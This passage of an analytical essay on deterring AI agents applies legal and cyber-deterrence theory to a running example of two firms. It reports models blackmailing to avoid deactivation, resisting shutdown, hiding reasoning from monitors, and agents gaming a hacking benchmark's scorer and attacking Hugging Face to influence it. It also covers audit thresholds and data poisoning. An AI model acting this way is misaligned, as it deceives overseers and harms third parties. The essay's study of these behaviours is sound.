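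They distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity connects an AI's action to a human behind it, which is enough to punish the operator. "Thick" identity identifies a lasting AI actor with coherent goals of its own. Deterring the AI itself requires thick identity, because a penalty that falls on a different AI doesn't deter the one that did wrong.

Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a new kind of company that AI agents would run.

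1. Identifiable people own the A-corp, which can hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name.
2. The A-corp holds the money and compute that its agents need for their goals.
3. The law recognises an action as the A-corp's only if it carries the A-corp's digital certificate. An AI manager controls the certificate and gives other agents limited permissions.
4. If the A-corp causes harm, it pays damages from its assets and has less left for its agents' goals.

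The managers would then have reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals, since any other agent might waste the assets or break the law at the A-corp's expense. Badly run A-corps would go out of business. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents with stable goals, and to respond to penalties even if none of the AIs inside them cares about the law. This assumes that the managing agents will need resources later to pursue their goals, which would not be true of an agent that exists for one hour to win one contract.

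The threat is also limited because an A-corp can't lose more than it owns. Suppose Brook's A-corp would gain 100 by stealing the price list and has a 30% chance of having to pay 400. Its expected loss is 120, so it doesn't steal the list. If it owns only 200, its expected loss is at most 60, so it does. Brook could weaken the threat by keeping few assets in its A-corp, unless Arden demanded a deposit before dealing with it. Like any identifier, the certificate also doesn't help against a thief that leaves it off, so Arden would still have to trace the theft.

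### Keeping a known offender out

Arden can also limit what the agent can do instead of trying to influence it. Johnson concludes that sanctions on agents without memory must work as access controls that the system enforces. If Arden cancels the agent's keys, it doesn't matter whether the agent remembers the theft or minds the penalty. Canceling the keys lowers the chance that the next attempt succeeds (s in the first section) but does nothing about the first attempt.

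Containment fails if the agent can return under a new name. Johnson's system gives each agent a reputation score of (good outcomes + 1) / (total outcomes + 2), so a new agent starts at 1/2. An agent with two good outcomes and six bad has a score of 0.30 and would gain by starting again, whereas one with 18 good outcomes and none bad would lose a score of 0.95. Johnson's rules reduce the gain by giving newcomers the least voting weight and no right to review other agents' work. Arden could similarly offer new accounts only a few delivery slots, although this would also restrict honest newcomers. Johnson tested other parts of the design in a simulation of 100 agents, but the simulation never triggered the graduated sanctions, so their effect is unknown.

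### Reasons to evade

DeBardeleben warns that an AI with a strong interest in its own survival might resist shutdown or hide its faults, so trying to recreate punishment for AI would produce evasion.

The first section's example shows how this can defeat a threat. With better detection, Arden had a 0.3 probability of punishing Brook's agent, and the penalty was 150. The agent held back because its expected loss of 45 exceeded its gain of 40. Suppose the agent can now spend 20 on hiding the evidence, which lowers the probability of punishment to 0.1. Its expected penalty falls to 15, so its total expected loss is 35, and it steals and hides the evidence. If the penalty were only 50, the agent would still steal, but it wouldn't hide the evidence, because spending 20 would reduce its expected penalty by only 10. A heavier penalty can thus lead to more concealment without preventing the theft.

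An AI agent threatened with shutdown may resist instead of complying. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI whose aims conflict with those of the people who may switch it off. For almost any such aims, the AI tries to avoid shutdown. Whether confronting people serves it better than complying depends partly on how much it values the future and how likely they are to switch it off. As an earlier section showed, an agent that cares more about the future is easier to deter in repeated dealings, but it also has more reason to fight a shutdown.

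Models may also learn to misbehave less visibly. In *Deviant Machines*, the criminologists Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) compare this to restrictive deterrence, in which an offender responds to the risk of punishment by offending more carefully. They cite experiments in which developers penalised what a model wrote in its visible reasoning, which then became harder to monitor.

### Telling a model how likely an audit is

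*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, is the most direct test of whether models respond to the probability of detection. It builds on a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues, in which AI models in a fictional workplace learned that someone was about to deactivate them, and some blackmailed the person responsible. The new study stated the probability of an audit in the model's instructions as 0, 5%, 10%, 50% or 95%. It tested Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek's R1, all released in 2025.

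Harmful behaviour declined by 18 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model, as the stated probability rose. The researchers changed only the stated probability, so this is good evidence that the statement itself affected behaviour. The effect didn't require any memory of an earlier punishment. As the probability rose, the models also mentioned it more often in their written reasoning.

The study also tested threatened consequences by telling some models that misconduct would lead to layoffs in the engineering team or to the deactivation of other agents. Neither threat had a consistent effect, although the models generally acknowledged the consequences in their reasoning. This only loosely resembles the evidence that the certainty of punishment deters humans better than its severity. The threatened losses fell on other people and other agents, so the study didn't test a heavier penalty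 for the model that misbehaved. That model was also already facing deactivation, so it had little more to lose.

The result does show that a model's stated reasoning is a poor guide to what changes its behaviour. The models wrote about both the probability and the consequences, but changed their behaviour only in response to the probability.

Telling a model about audits may also work because it makes the situation look like a test. To check this, the researchers told the models that the scenario was a behavioural evaluation. Sonnet 4 then behaved about as well as it did under a high audit probability, and R1 improved partly, but Opus 4 hardly changed. Suspicion of a test could therefore explain much of the effect on Sonnet 4. It is a less likely explanation for Opus 4, which responded to the audit probability but barely to being told that the scenario was an evaluation.

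This threat came from an overseer who wrote the model's instructions. Brook's agent would have more reason to doubt a warning from Arden, since any company can claim to check its logs. A stated probability also deters a calculating agent only if the checks are accurate, as *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) shows in a model of an auditor and an AI that does the work. In simplified notation, the AI gains by behaving well if

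p(1 − 2ε)(t − f)L > G

Here p is the chance of an audit, t the chance that the audit flags bad work, and f the chance that it flags good work. L is what the AI loses when flagged, G is its gain from misbehaving, and ε is the chance that work turns out the opposite of what the AI intended. With L = 100, G = 20, t = 0.9, f = 0.1 and ε = 0, the auditor must check more than 25% of the time to deter misbehavior. With ε = 0.1, that threshold rises to 31%. If the audit flags 60% of bad work and 40% of good work, even constant audits don't deter. As in the repeated dealings between Arden and Brook, the gap between the rates of correct and false accusations matters more than the number of checks.

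### When agents expected an audit and attacked

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a large number of agents responded to an expected check outside a fictional scenario. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) draws on OpenAI's accounts and the independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agent runs on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tests. Some agents improvised a message board, which about 1,200 agents found and used to exchange more than 70,000 messages.

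Many agents had come to the board because their own tasks were very hard or impossible. No model had yet solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the set, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed there. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task without solving it. After that, they only needed confidence that the scorer would accept those answers.

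The published description of ExploitGym states that a judge checks whether an agent reached its answer by the intended route. The agents thought this applied to their own test, and many joined the attack on Hugging Face to learn more about the scorer. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, the investigators classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it. A quarter were following an assignment from another agent. OpenAI's own version of the test didn't check the route, so the attack didn't improve the agents' scores.

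Expecting an audit therefore encouraged the attack at OpenAI, whereas it reduced blackmail in the laboratory. The laboratory audit threatened to expose the harmful act itself. At OpenAI, the agents expected a check on an answer they already had, and attacking another company's systems looked like a way to get past it. So Arden should be careful about announcing an inspection that an agent could hope to influence. If Brook's agent expects to lose a contract because of a record it could alter, announcing the inspection gives it a reason to attack the record.

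If the agents feared punishment, it did little to stop them. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them joined the attack. Only 28 of the 684 attackers in the detailed record stopped attacking while they were still running, so a deterrent would have had to work before they joined.

### Graber's threshold

Graber models the choice each agent faced. Let π be the probability that the agent assigns to the scorer checking how it got its answer. In the model, no agent attacks unless π exceeds

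π** = η / (η + ψ + εaM̄)

η is the perceived hazard, which includes the risk of detection. ψ measures how far a single attacker could alter the record that the scorer relies on. εaM̄ measures how far all the attackers together could alter it, and grows with M̄, the largest number of agents present. (This ε is unrelated to the one in the audit formula.) A greater hazard raises the threshold, so the agents must be surer of a check before an attack makes sense to them. Greater power over the record lowers it. The values below are invented to illustrate this.

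| Perceived hazard (η) | Power over the record (ψ + εaM̄) | Threshold (π**) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.20 |

If the agents think a check is 60% likely, a hazard of 4 rules out an attack while their power over the record is 1, but not once it reaches 4. A threat strong enough to deter one agent may therefore fail against a group that can do more damage together.

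Rearranging the formula shows a further weakness. At the threshold, π(ψ + εaM̄) = (1 − π)η. One reading is that the hazard matters only to the extent that an agent expects its answer to pass anyway, because only then does it have a score to lose. If an agent is certain that its answer will fail, it has nothing to lose, and no hazard, however large, rules out an attack. This is again Schelling's point about reassurance, that a threat needs to leave the other side something worth keeping.

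Lemieux and Abouzeid recommend giving agents feasible goals and permitted exits, which fits this reading. In the incidents they examined, the agents had a goal, found the permitted route blocked and looked for another. OpenAI could, for example, let an agent report that a task is impossible without being worse off for it. In the inequality for Arden and Brook, this would lower g, the gain from a violation, without requiring a heavier punishment.

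The formula is less secure than it looks. Graber's first version didn't match the record of the incident, and each mismatch led to a refinement, so the later versions were partly fitted to the data they explain. The model covers the roughly 700 agents that responded to discoveries on the board, but it doesn't explain the dozen or so that made those discoveries and largely determined when the attack happened. In the account that finally fits the record, the agents respond separately to public news instead of influencing one another, which makes the collective part of the formula less important. Nobody assigned different hazards to different agents, so the incident can't show how many attacks a stronger threat would have prevented.

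We also infer what the agents wanted and believed from their messages and reasoning. Lemieux and Abouzeid use words such as "believed" only to report what a reasoning record contains, and the same caution applies to Graber's π. Knowing that they were in a test didn't restrain these agents. The test gave them their motive for attacking a real company.

The agents feared disqualification by a scorer, which was an overseer. In Graber's model, they did not weigh any threat from Hugging Face, the victim. The agents were closer to peers with one another, and they developed conventions for owning tasks and for telling one another to hold or stop. But they were not all equals, because coordinators also handed out assignments, and one coordinator handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

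### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studies a situation closer to that of peers. Payne had three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers with no authority above them. One power had better technology and the other had stronger conventional forces. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

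On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. They then moved simultaneously, each announcing an intention and choosing an action that could differ from it. The actions ranged from surrender through conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war.

Threats seldom made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18% of those that reached the level of tactical nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. The few threats that worked came from players who had already shown they would act. Simply having a stronger arsenal did not help.

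These figures don't measure deterrence very well, because successful deterrence leaves no attack to count. They describe crises already under way, where one side was trying to make the other retreat, which is usually harder than persuading it not to start. The setup also favoured fighting on. Every game produced a winner, the briefings gave the leaders personalities, and in some scenarios a player was told that its opportunity would not return. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial.

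The games do contain evidence that models consider how an opponent will respond. GPT-5.2 showed restraint when there was no deadline, and its opponents noted this in their reasoning and escalated. It lost all four such games against other models. With a deadline approaching, it became far more willing to escalate and won six of eight. Payne also describes an earlier study of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that betrayed it. Arden would be unwise to assume that showing restraint will be enough to make Brook's agent do the same.

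Payne also reports that high credibility on both sides sped up escalation, but the evidence for this is thin because he compares only three games in which models played copies of themselves.

| Game | Each side's credibility | Length | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | high | 7 turns | nuclear use by turn 4 |
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | high | 40 turns | never went beyond nuclear signalling |
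| Gemini against Gemini | low | 9 turns | reached the nuclear level on turn 1 |

The two high-credibility games had opposite outcomes and used different scenarios. They show that credible threats don't guarantee peace, but not that credibility causes escalation.

Claude's announced intentions were unreliable when the stakes were high. Its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but were harsher than announced 70% of the time at middle levels. If Brook's agent behaved this way, Arden could learn little from its record of keeping small promises about what it would do in a serious dispute.

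Accidents added to the danger. The simulation occasionally replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew. This happened at least once in 86% of games, and it turned two of GPT-5.2's choices into all-out nuclear war. Some players considered using their own accidents to seem more reckless. A mistake by Brook's agent might therefore do lasting damage even if the agent recognized it, because the agent could choose to exploit Arden's fear instead of explaining.

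Payne required the models to write out their reasoning before acting. He treats much of it as real strategic thought, but it may be an imitation of the Cold War strategists in the models' training data. The models' moves are stronger evidence than their explanations, though they were made in a setting recognizable as a game.

### Games in which agents can punish each other

Public-goods games test whether models will punish others at a loss to themselves, as Arden would have to if it suspended the load-sharing. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of the same model play for 15 rounds. In each round, an agent chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't. It could then contribute some of its 20 tokens to a fund, which grew by 60% and was split equally among all members. Agents in the first group received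 another 20 tokens to spend on rewards and punishments. Each token spent on a reward gave another agent one token, and each token spent on a punishment took three tokens from another agent.

Nobody had authority over the players, so they were peers. The table compares some of the models with people in the earlier experiment that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues based their design on.

| Players | Average contribution | Punishments for each reward |
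|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 0.88 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 |

Llama contributed as much as people did and hardly ever punished. The o1 models, which reason at length before answering, contributed much less, and o1-mini gave a quarter of its tokens or less in 69% of cases. The cooperative models kept contributions high through rewards rather than punishment. Rewards are also less wasteful in this game, since a reward only moves a token while a punishment destroys four tokens in all.

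Mild agents get along well until one of them starts to steal. In the game, each model played only with copies of itself, so the results don't show whether a group of Llama agents would punish an agent that took advantage of them. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Punishing a player during a game can improve its later behaviour only if the player responds to earlier rounds, and some models may hardly do so. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft, Teo (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes in a game where groups of four choose how many tokens to contribute in each of ten rounds. People usually start by contributing about half their tokens and then gradually give less. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose, whatever the model's size. Teo concludes that the models choose a strategy based on the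 kind of game and don't revise their beliefs about the other players during play. If that is right, a penalty in one round might do little to change such an agent's behaviour in the next.

The same models cooperated more when Teo told them that the game had no fixed end than when told that it had one, as a calculating player would. But the number of rounds remaining didn't affect how much they cooperated, and they kept contributing in the last round, when nobody could respond any more. This may be peculiar to Qwen 2.5, since Teo cites a benchmark of 25 models by Affonso in which cooperation collapsed in the last round. For an agent built on a model of this kind, how the relationship was described would matter more than how long it actually lasted. If Arden wanted to threaten such an agent with an end to the load-sharing, Arden should first make clear that the arrangement would otherwise continue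 indefinitely.

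## When to use barriers, punishment or both

Threats of punishment deter some AI agents but hardly affect others, so Arden can't rely on them to protect everything. It also lacks the resources to put barriers around everything, so it has to choose barriers, punishment or both for each thing it guards.

Lawmakers face a similar choice when deciding whether to lock people out of a place or fine those who do damage there. The economist Steven Shavell explains what the choice should depend on in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003), which develops an analysis he sketched in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993).

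### Before the act, after the act, or after the harm

The law can intervene before an act, after an act, or only after the act has done harm. A fence around a reservoir stops people from polluting it. A fine for running a hotel without sprinklers punishes an act, even if there is never a fire. A court that awards damages to an injured pedestrian responds to harm.

Arden has the same options. It can encrypt its price list, suspend Brook for opening the file, or suspend Brook only after Brook has used the prices to win a contract.

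Shavell argues that the best time to intervene depends on who knows how dangerous an act is, whether punishment would be likely and large enough to deter it, and what each method costs.

If the state doesn't know how dangerous an exposed live wire is, it does better to wait and punish any injury, because the injury is evidence of the danger. If it can't tell which gun owners will threaten people, it may let everyone carry a gun and punish those who brandish one. Early intervention makes more sense when the state knows more than the person acting. A penalty for causing cancer won't deter a farmer who doesn't know that an insecticide causes it, although the state could also tell the farmer about the risk.

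Punishment works badly when the culprit is hard to catch or has little to lose. Fencing a reservoir makes sense because a polluter could easily slip away, and a fence is cheaper than posting guards around it. Preventing driving offences would be far too expensive, because it would take a police officer in every car.

Punishing only harm saves effort, since most dangerous acts turn out harmless. Shavell guesses that courts would have at least a thousand times as many cases if they had to judge every careless act that might cause an accident. But waiting for harm requires a much larger penalty. In his example, an act gives someone a benefit of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so the act does more harm than good.

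- If the state punishes only harm, the person pays one time in ten. The threat deters only someone who has at least 500 to lose, because 10% of 500 is 50.
- If the state punishes every such act, the person is certain to pay, and having 50 to lose is enough.

Someone with assets of 200 would therefore ignore a penalty for harm but obey a penalty for the act.

Peers can seldom impose large losses on each other, so it matters whether they punish every attempt they catch or only those that cause harm. Suppose Brook's agent would gain 50 by running an untested program on Arden's dispatch system, with a 10% chance of a crash that costs Arden 1,000. The heaviest punishment Arden can credibly threaten is the six-week suspension of load-sharing, which costs Brook 300. If Arden suspends Brook only after a crash, the agent expects to lose 30, which is less than it would gain, so it runs the program.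 If Arden suspends Brook whenever it catches the agent running one, it can deter the agent by catching and tracing slightly more than one attempt in six. If it catches nearly every attempt, a suspension that costs each company 60 is enough, and Arden is more likely to carry that out.

### When each peer is its own enforcer

Shavell assumes a state that adds up everyone's benefits and subtracts the harms and the costs of enforcement. Arden counts only its own gains and losses, so it may block something that would help Brook far more than it would hurt Arden.

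A state can also prevent an act by force, such as by taking away a gun, locking the doors of a power plant or imprisoning someone. It would be a violation for Arden to treat Brook in a similar way, so Arden can use only its own barriers for prevention.

Punishment is also harder without a state. Shavell recommends letting victims start legal action when they already know who harmed them, as after most car accidents. He prefers public enforcement when finding the culprit takes effort or when the culprit might retaliate. Both conditions apply to a theft by a capable AI agent, and Arden has no public enforcer to call. Peers should therefore rely more on barriers than they would under a state.

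Peers may also choose not to punish. Siebens and Pytlak (2025), in *Beyond Denial*, observe that states have to enforce international law themselves and usually avoid harsh penalties for espionage because they don't want to face the same penalties for their own spying. If Arden's agent sometimes probes Brook's systems, Arden has the same reason to be lenient. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, model when a victim should publicly blame an attacker, and find that under some conditions it is rational to tolerate the attack.

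### How barriers make punishment work better

A barrier that eventually fails can still give Arden time to notice the intruder. Suppose Arden has a 5% chance of noticing an intruder in any hour. An intruder that needs only one hour will almost certainly finish unnoticed. If it needs 15.4 hours, the median time GPT-6.2 Astra took to get through AISI's hardened network, Arden has a 55% chance of noticing it. GPT-6 Astra's 42.6 hours would raise the chance to 89%. Faster attackers therefore weaken deterrence as well as the barrier, because they leave less time for detection.

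Barriers also help to reveal intent. If the price list has no login, Brook's agent might open it by following a wrong link. Suppose there are ten such accidents and one deliberate theft a year. When Arden finds that someone has opened the file, there is only a 9% chance that it was deliberate. If Arden adds a login that stops 99% of accidents and half of all thefts, that chance rises to 83%, which is above the 75% certainty that Arden needed before punishing anyone. Although the login stops only half of the thefts, it removes most of the false alarms, and Baliga and colleagues show that fewer false alarms strengthen deterrence.

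A barrier can also reduce the number of suspects. *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, an article in *International Security*, notes that good defences can eliminate most attacks by unsophisticated users, which lets defenders concentrate on the most capable ones. If 20 equally suspicious companies could have taken the list, then to be 75% sure that one of them did, Arden needs a clue that is 57 times as likely if that company is guilty as if any other is. If only three could have got past the barrier, a clue six times as likely is enough. The number of suspects may not stay small, since freely available models are only months behind the best ones.

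Some of the benefit to Arden may come at another company's expense. The same article lists deflecting offenders among the basic techniques of crime prevention, and an agent that finds Arden's data well guarded may steal from Calder instead. Suppose an outsider will rob whichever company has the weaker barrier, and the victim loses 200. With equal barriers, Arden and Calder each expect to lose 100. Arden can avoid its loss by spending 30 on a better barrier, but then Calder expects to lose 200 and has reason to match Arden's barrier. Once it does, each company has spent 30 and again expects to lose 100. An agreement to punish a theft from either company would avoid this contest, because the thief couldn't escape the threat by changing its target.

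### How punishment makes barriers cheaper

In the first section's example, Arden needed a barrier that failed at most 10% of the time without a threat of punishment. If Brook's agent expects to lose 30 through punishment, the barrier can fail up to 40% of the time.

Punishment also lets the companies exchange more. Suppose letting the agents talk freely, rather than through the narrow link, would be worth 80 a week to Arden but carry a 30% weekly risk of a theft costing 200. Arden would then gain 20 a week on average, less than the 30 it gets from the narrow link. If a threat of punishment cut the risk to 10%, Arden would gain 60 a week, more than the 50 it would get from even a perfectly safe narrow link.

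Shavell explains why the law often uses both methods for the same danger. An inspector can easily check whether a restaurant has sprinklers, but can't keep checking whether the cooks leave oily rags in a cupboard. The law therefore requires the sprinklers and relies on the threat of a lawsuit to make owners careful about the rags. Arden can likewise use access controls wherever it can write a simple rule, and punish manipulation in conversations because it can't list every forbidden sentence in advance.

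### The dispute over relying on denial

Governments have argued for years about how much barriers can deter attackers by themselves. According to *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, interest in deterrence by denial, which relies on barriers, revived because attackers are hard to identify. In 2010 the American deputy defence secretary, William Lynn, said that deterrence would depend more on denying attackers any benefit than on retaliation. But according to the same article, some attacks by the military or intelligence agencies of major powers will probably get through most defences. The Pentagon's 2015 strategy put more emphasis on retaliation than its 2011 strategy had.

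Siebens and Pytlak think governments now rely too much on denial. An army that fails to break through a defensive line loses soldiers and equipment, so its next attack is weaker. After a failed cyberattack, the attacker may lose a hacking tool but can try again almost as easily. The next attempt may even be more likely to succeed, because the attacker has learned about the defences. Siebens and Pytlak still consider defence essential, but want governments to say which acts they will punish and then punish them. Microsoft funded their report, and it would benefit if governments did more to deter the constant attacks it defends its customers against.

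The low price of AI attacks supports their argument. In the earlier example, Brook's agent spent about $5,600 on average to get through a barrier that failed 3% of the time. Suppose the agent learns enough from each failed attempt to raise its chance of success by one percentage point. It then needs about 11 attempts on average instead of 33 and spends about $1,800.

The argument is weaker for barriers that reveal nothing when an attack fails. A wrong guess at a 128-bit key rules out only that key. Defenders can also make attackers lose something when they fail. *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* points out that a victim can publish an anonymous attacker's code so that everyone repairs the flaw it exploits. The attacker then loses a tool that may have been expensive to develop, and nobody has to identify the attacker. The article calls this punishment, though by the first section's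 test it is denial.

There is also little evidence that punishment works. Siebens and Pytlak report that states that have been publicly blamed for cyberattacks don't appear to have reduced them much, and that the effect of sanctions needs more study. They attribute the poor record to vague and inconsistent threats. That explanation is plausible, but it means the policy they recommend is largely untested.

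The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* (2019) treats denial and punishment as complements. Denial works better against criminals and other non-state attackers than against major states, whose agencies can penetrate most defences with enough time and effort. Good defences and a threat of punishment can together change whether those states think an attack is worthwhile. A peer is like a major state in this respect because it can probably get through most of Arden's barriers if it keeps trying.

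### Threatening to sabotage an AI project

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for relations between states that combines denial and punishment in a single threat. If a state detected a rival project that might produce an AI powerful enough to dominate everyone else, it would sabotage the project. Sabotage could begin with secret interference and escalate through open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that states would probably make such threats anyway, and that stabilising measures could turn them into a working deterrent.

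A threat to sabotage a rival's project resembles denial because the rival expects the project to fail, but it also resembles punishment because the saboteur must find out whose project it is, cross a boundary and risk retaliation. In the running example, Arden would be threatening to break into Brook's systems and wreck a new AI model before Brook finishes it.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the AI safety group MIRI (Machine Intelligence Research Institute), tests the MAIM proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence.

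| Condition | MIRI's assessment |
|---|---|
| The rival can't get the dangerous AI without crossing the red line | doubtful, because abilities improve gradually and across many tasks at once |
| Others can monitor the line | doubtful, because even developers can't predict what a model will be able to do |
| Others can state the line clearly | doubtful, for the same reasons |
| The threatener is able to carry out the threat | weak, because sabotage would probably only delay the project |
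| The threatener is willing to carry it out | uncertain, because open attacks could lead to war |
| The loss outweighs the gain | doubtful, because the gain might be lasting dominance |
| The rival responds to costs and benefits | unclear, because fear could make leaders either cautious or reckless |

There are fairly concrete reasons to doubt how well rivals can sabotage each other's AI projects. Developers who discover tampering with a model in training can return to an earlier saved version. According to MIRI, even the Stuxnet worm probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the simulated crises that MIRI's author has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making progress. The author admits that this is a small sample.

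If sabotage only delays a project, a state that expects the project to bring lasting dominance may accept the delay. Its rival would then have to threaten damage outside the project, which is plainly punishment and more likely to escalate.

Barriers can also make deterrence depend on more extreme threats. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over a race, but warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, the threat would depend entirely on missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. A company that secured its AI model against thieves would also remove a rival state's mildest ways to stop it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that stability requires each side to see enough of the other's work and be able to sabotage it. It is more optimistic, because states could deliberately make their work easier to see and to sabotage.

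MIRI would rather intervene earlier, when someone makes advanced chips or gathers many chips in one data centre. In Shavell's terms, this targets an act that is easier to observe and still leaves time to respond. It also blocks some harmless projects, just as a ban on carrying guns affects people who would never have threatened anyone. MIRI accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

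### Four violations

Arden can apply Shavell's considerations to the things that Brook's agent might do. The choices in the table are inferences from his analysis.

| Violation | Would Arden notice? | Can Arden undo it? | Main protection | When to punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying data | perhaps never | no | encryption and access control | after any unauthorised read |
| Using compute | usually, from its usage records | it can stop the jobs but not recover the time | metering and a charge | according to the time taken |
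| Corrupting results | often late | yes, if a clean copy survives | control over who can write, and random checks | after any unauthorised change |
| Irreversible destruction | usually at once | no | copies out of reach | after a failed attempt |

If Arden punishes another agent for copying its data only when it notices harm, it will seldom punish, because it may never connect a lost contract with the theft. Arden should encrypt the data, which takes little effort, and punish any unauthorised read that gets past the encryption. It can use false prices or canaries to trace the reader.

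**Using compute.** Processor time is easy to measure, and the loss grows with the amount taken. If a job costs Arden 40 and Arden traces four out of five such jobs, a charge of 50 per traced job makes Brook's agent expect to pay the full cost on average. Arden could deduct the charge from what it owes Brook for shared lorries. At night, an hour on Arden's idle machines might be worth 30 to Brook and cost Arden only 5. A barrier would waste that hour, but a published price would give Brook consent to use it. Grossman's conditions for an open border are also easiest to meet for compute.

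**Corrupting results.** If Brook's agent slightly changes the distances in Arden's route data, Arden will quote wrong prices and may blame its own software. Shavell similarly notes that victims of food poisoning may be unable to trace its source, so inspectors check kitchens before anyone falls ill. Arden can check for corruption by recalculating a random tenth of its quotes from a protected copy of the data. This gives it an 88% chance of catching at least one bad quote if Brook's agent has corrupted 20, but only a 27% chance if it has corrupted three.

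Checking is harder when the target is an AI model's training data. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports research finding that the number of poisoned samples needed to corrupt a language model stays nearly constant as the training set grows. Suppose 100 are enough, and Arden can check 1,000 records. It has a 63% chance of finding at least one poisoned sample in a set of 100,000 records, but only a 1% chance in a set of ten million. For large training sets, Arden should therefore put most of its effort into controlling who can add data.

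**Irreversible destruction.** The Strategist suggests that deterring a major state from destroying an electricity grid may be easier than deterring lesser attacks, because the damage is too serious to ignore and the victim can respond with sanctions or military force as well as cyberattacks. But states sometimes carry out visible attacks on valuable targets. Help Net Security reports that Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and that debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. Better passwords wouldn't have protected the data centres, but customers with copies of their data elsewhere could recover it.

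Arden's threats are much weaker than a state's. If Brook would gain 400 from Arden's collapse, the threat of losing 300 from a suspension of lorry sharing wouldn't deter it, even if Arden were certain to identify the culprit. Arden might also have no business left after a collapse, in which case Brook would lose the sharing anyway and the suspension would add nothing. Arden should therefore punish failed attempts, while it still has something to withhold, and rely on protected backups if an attempt succeeds.
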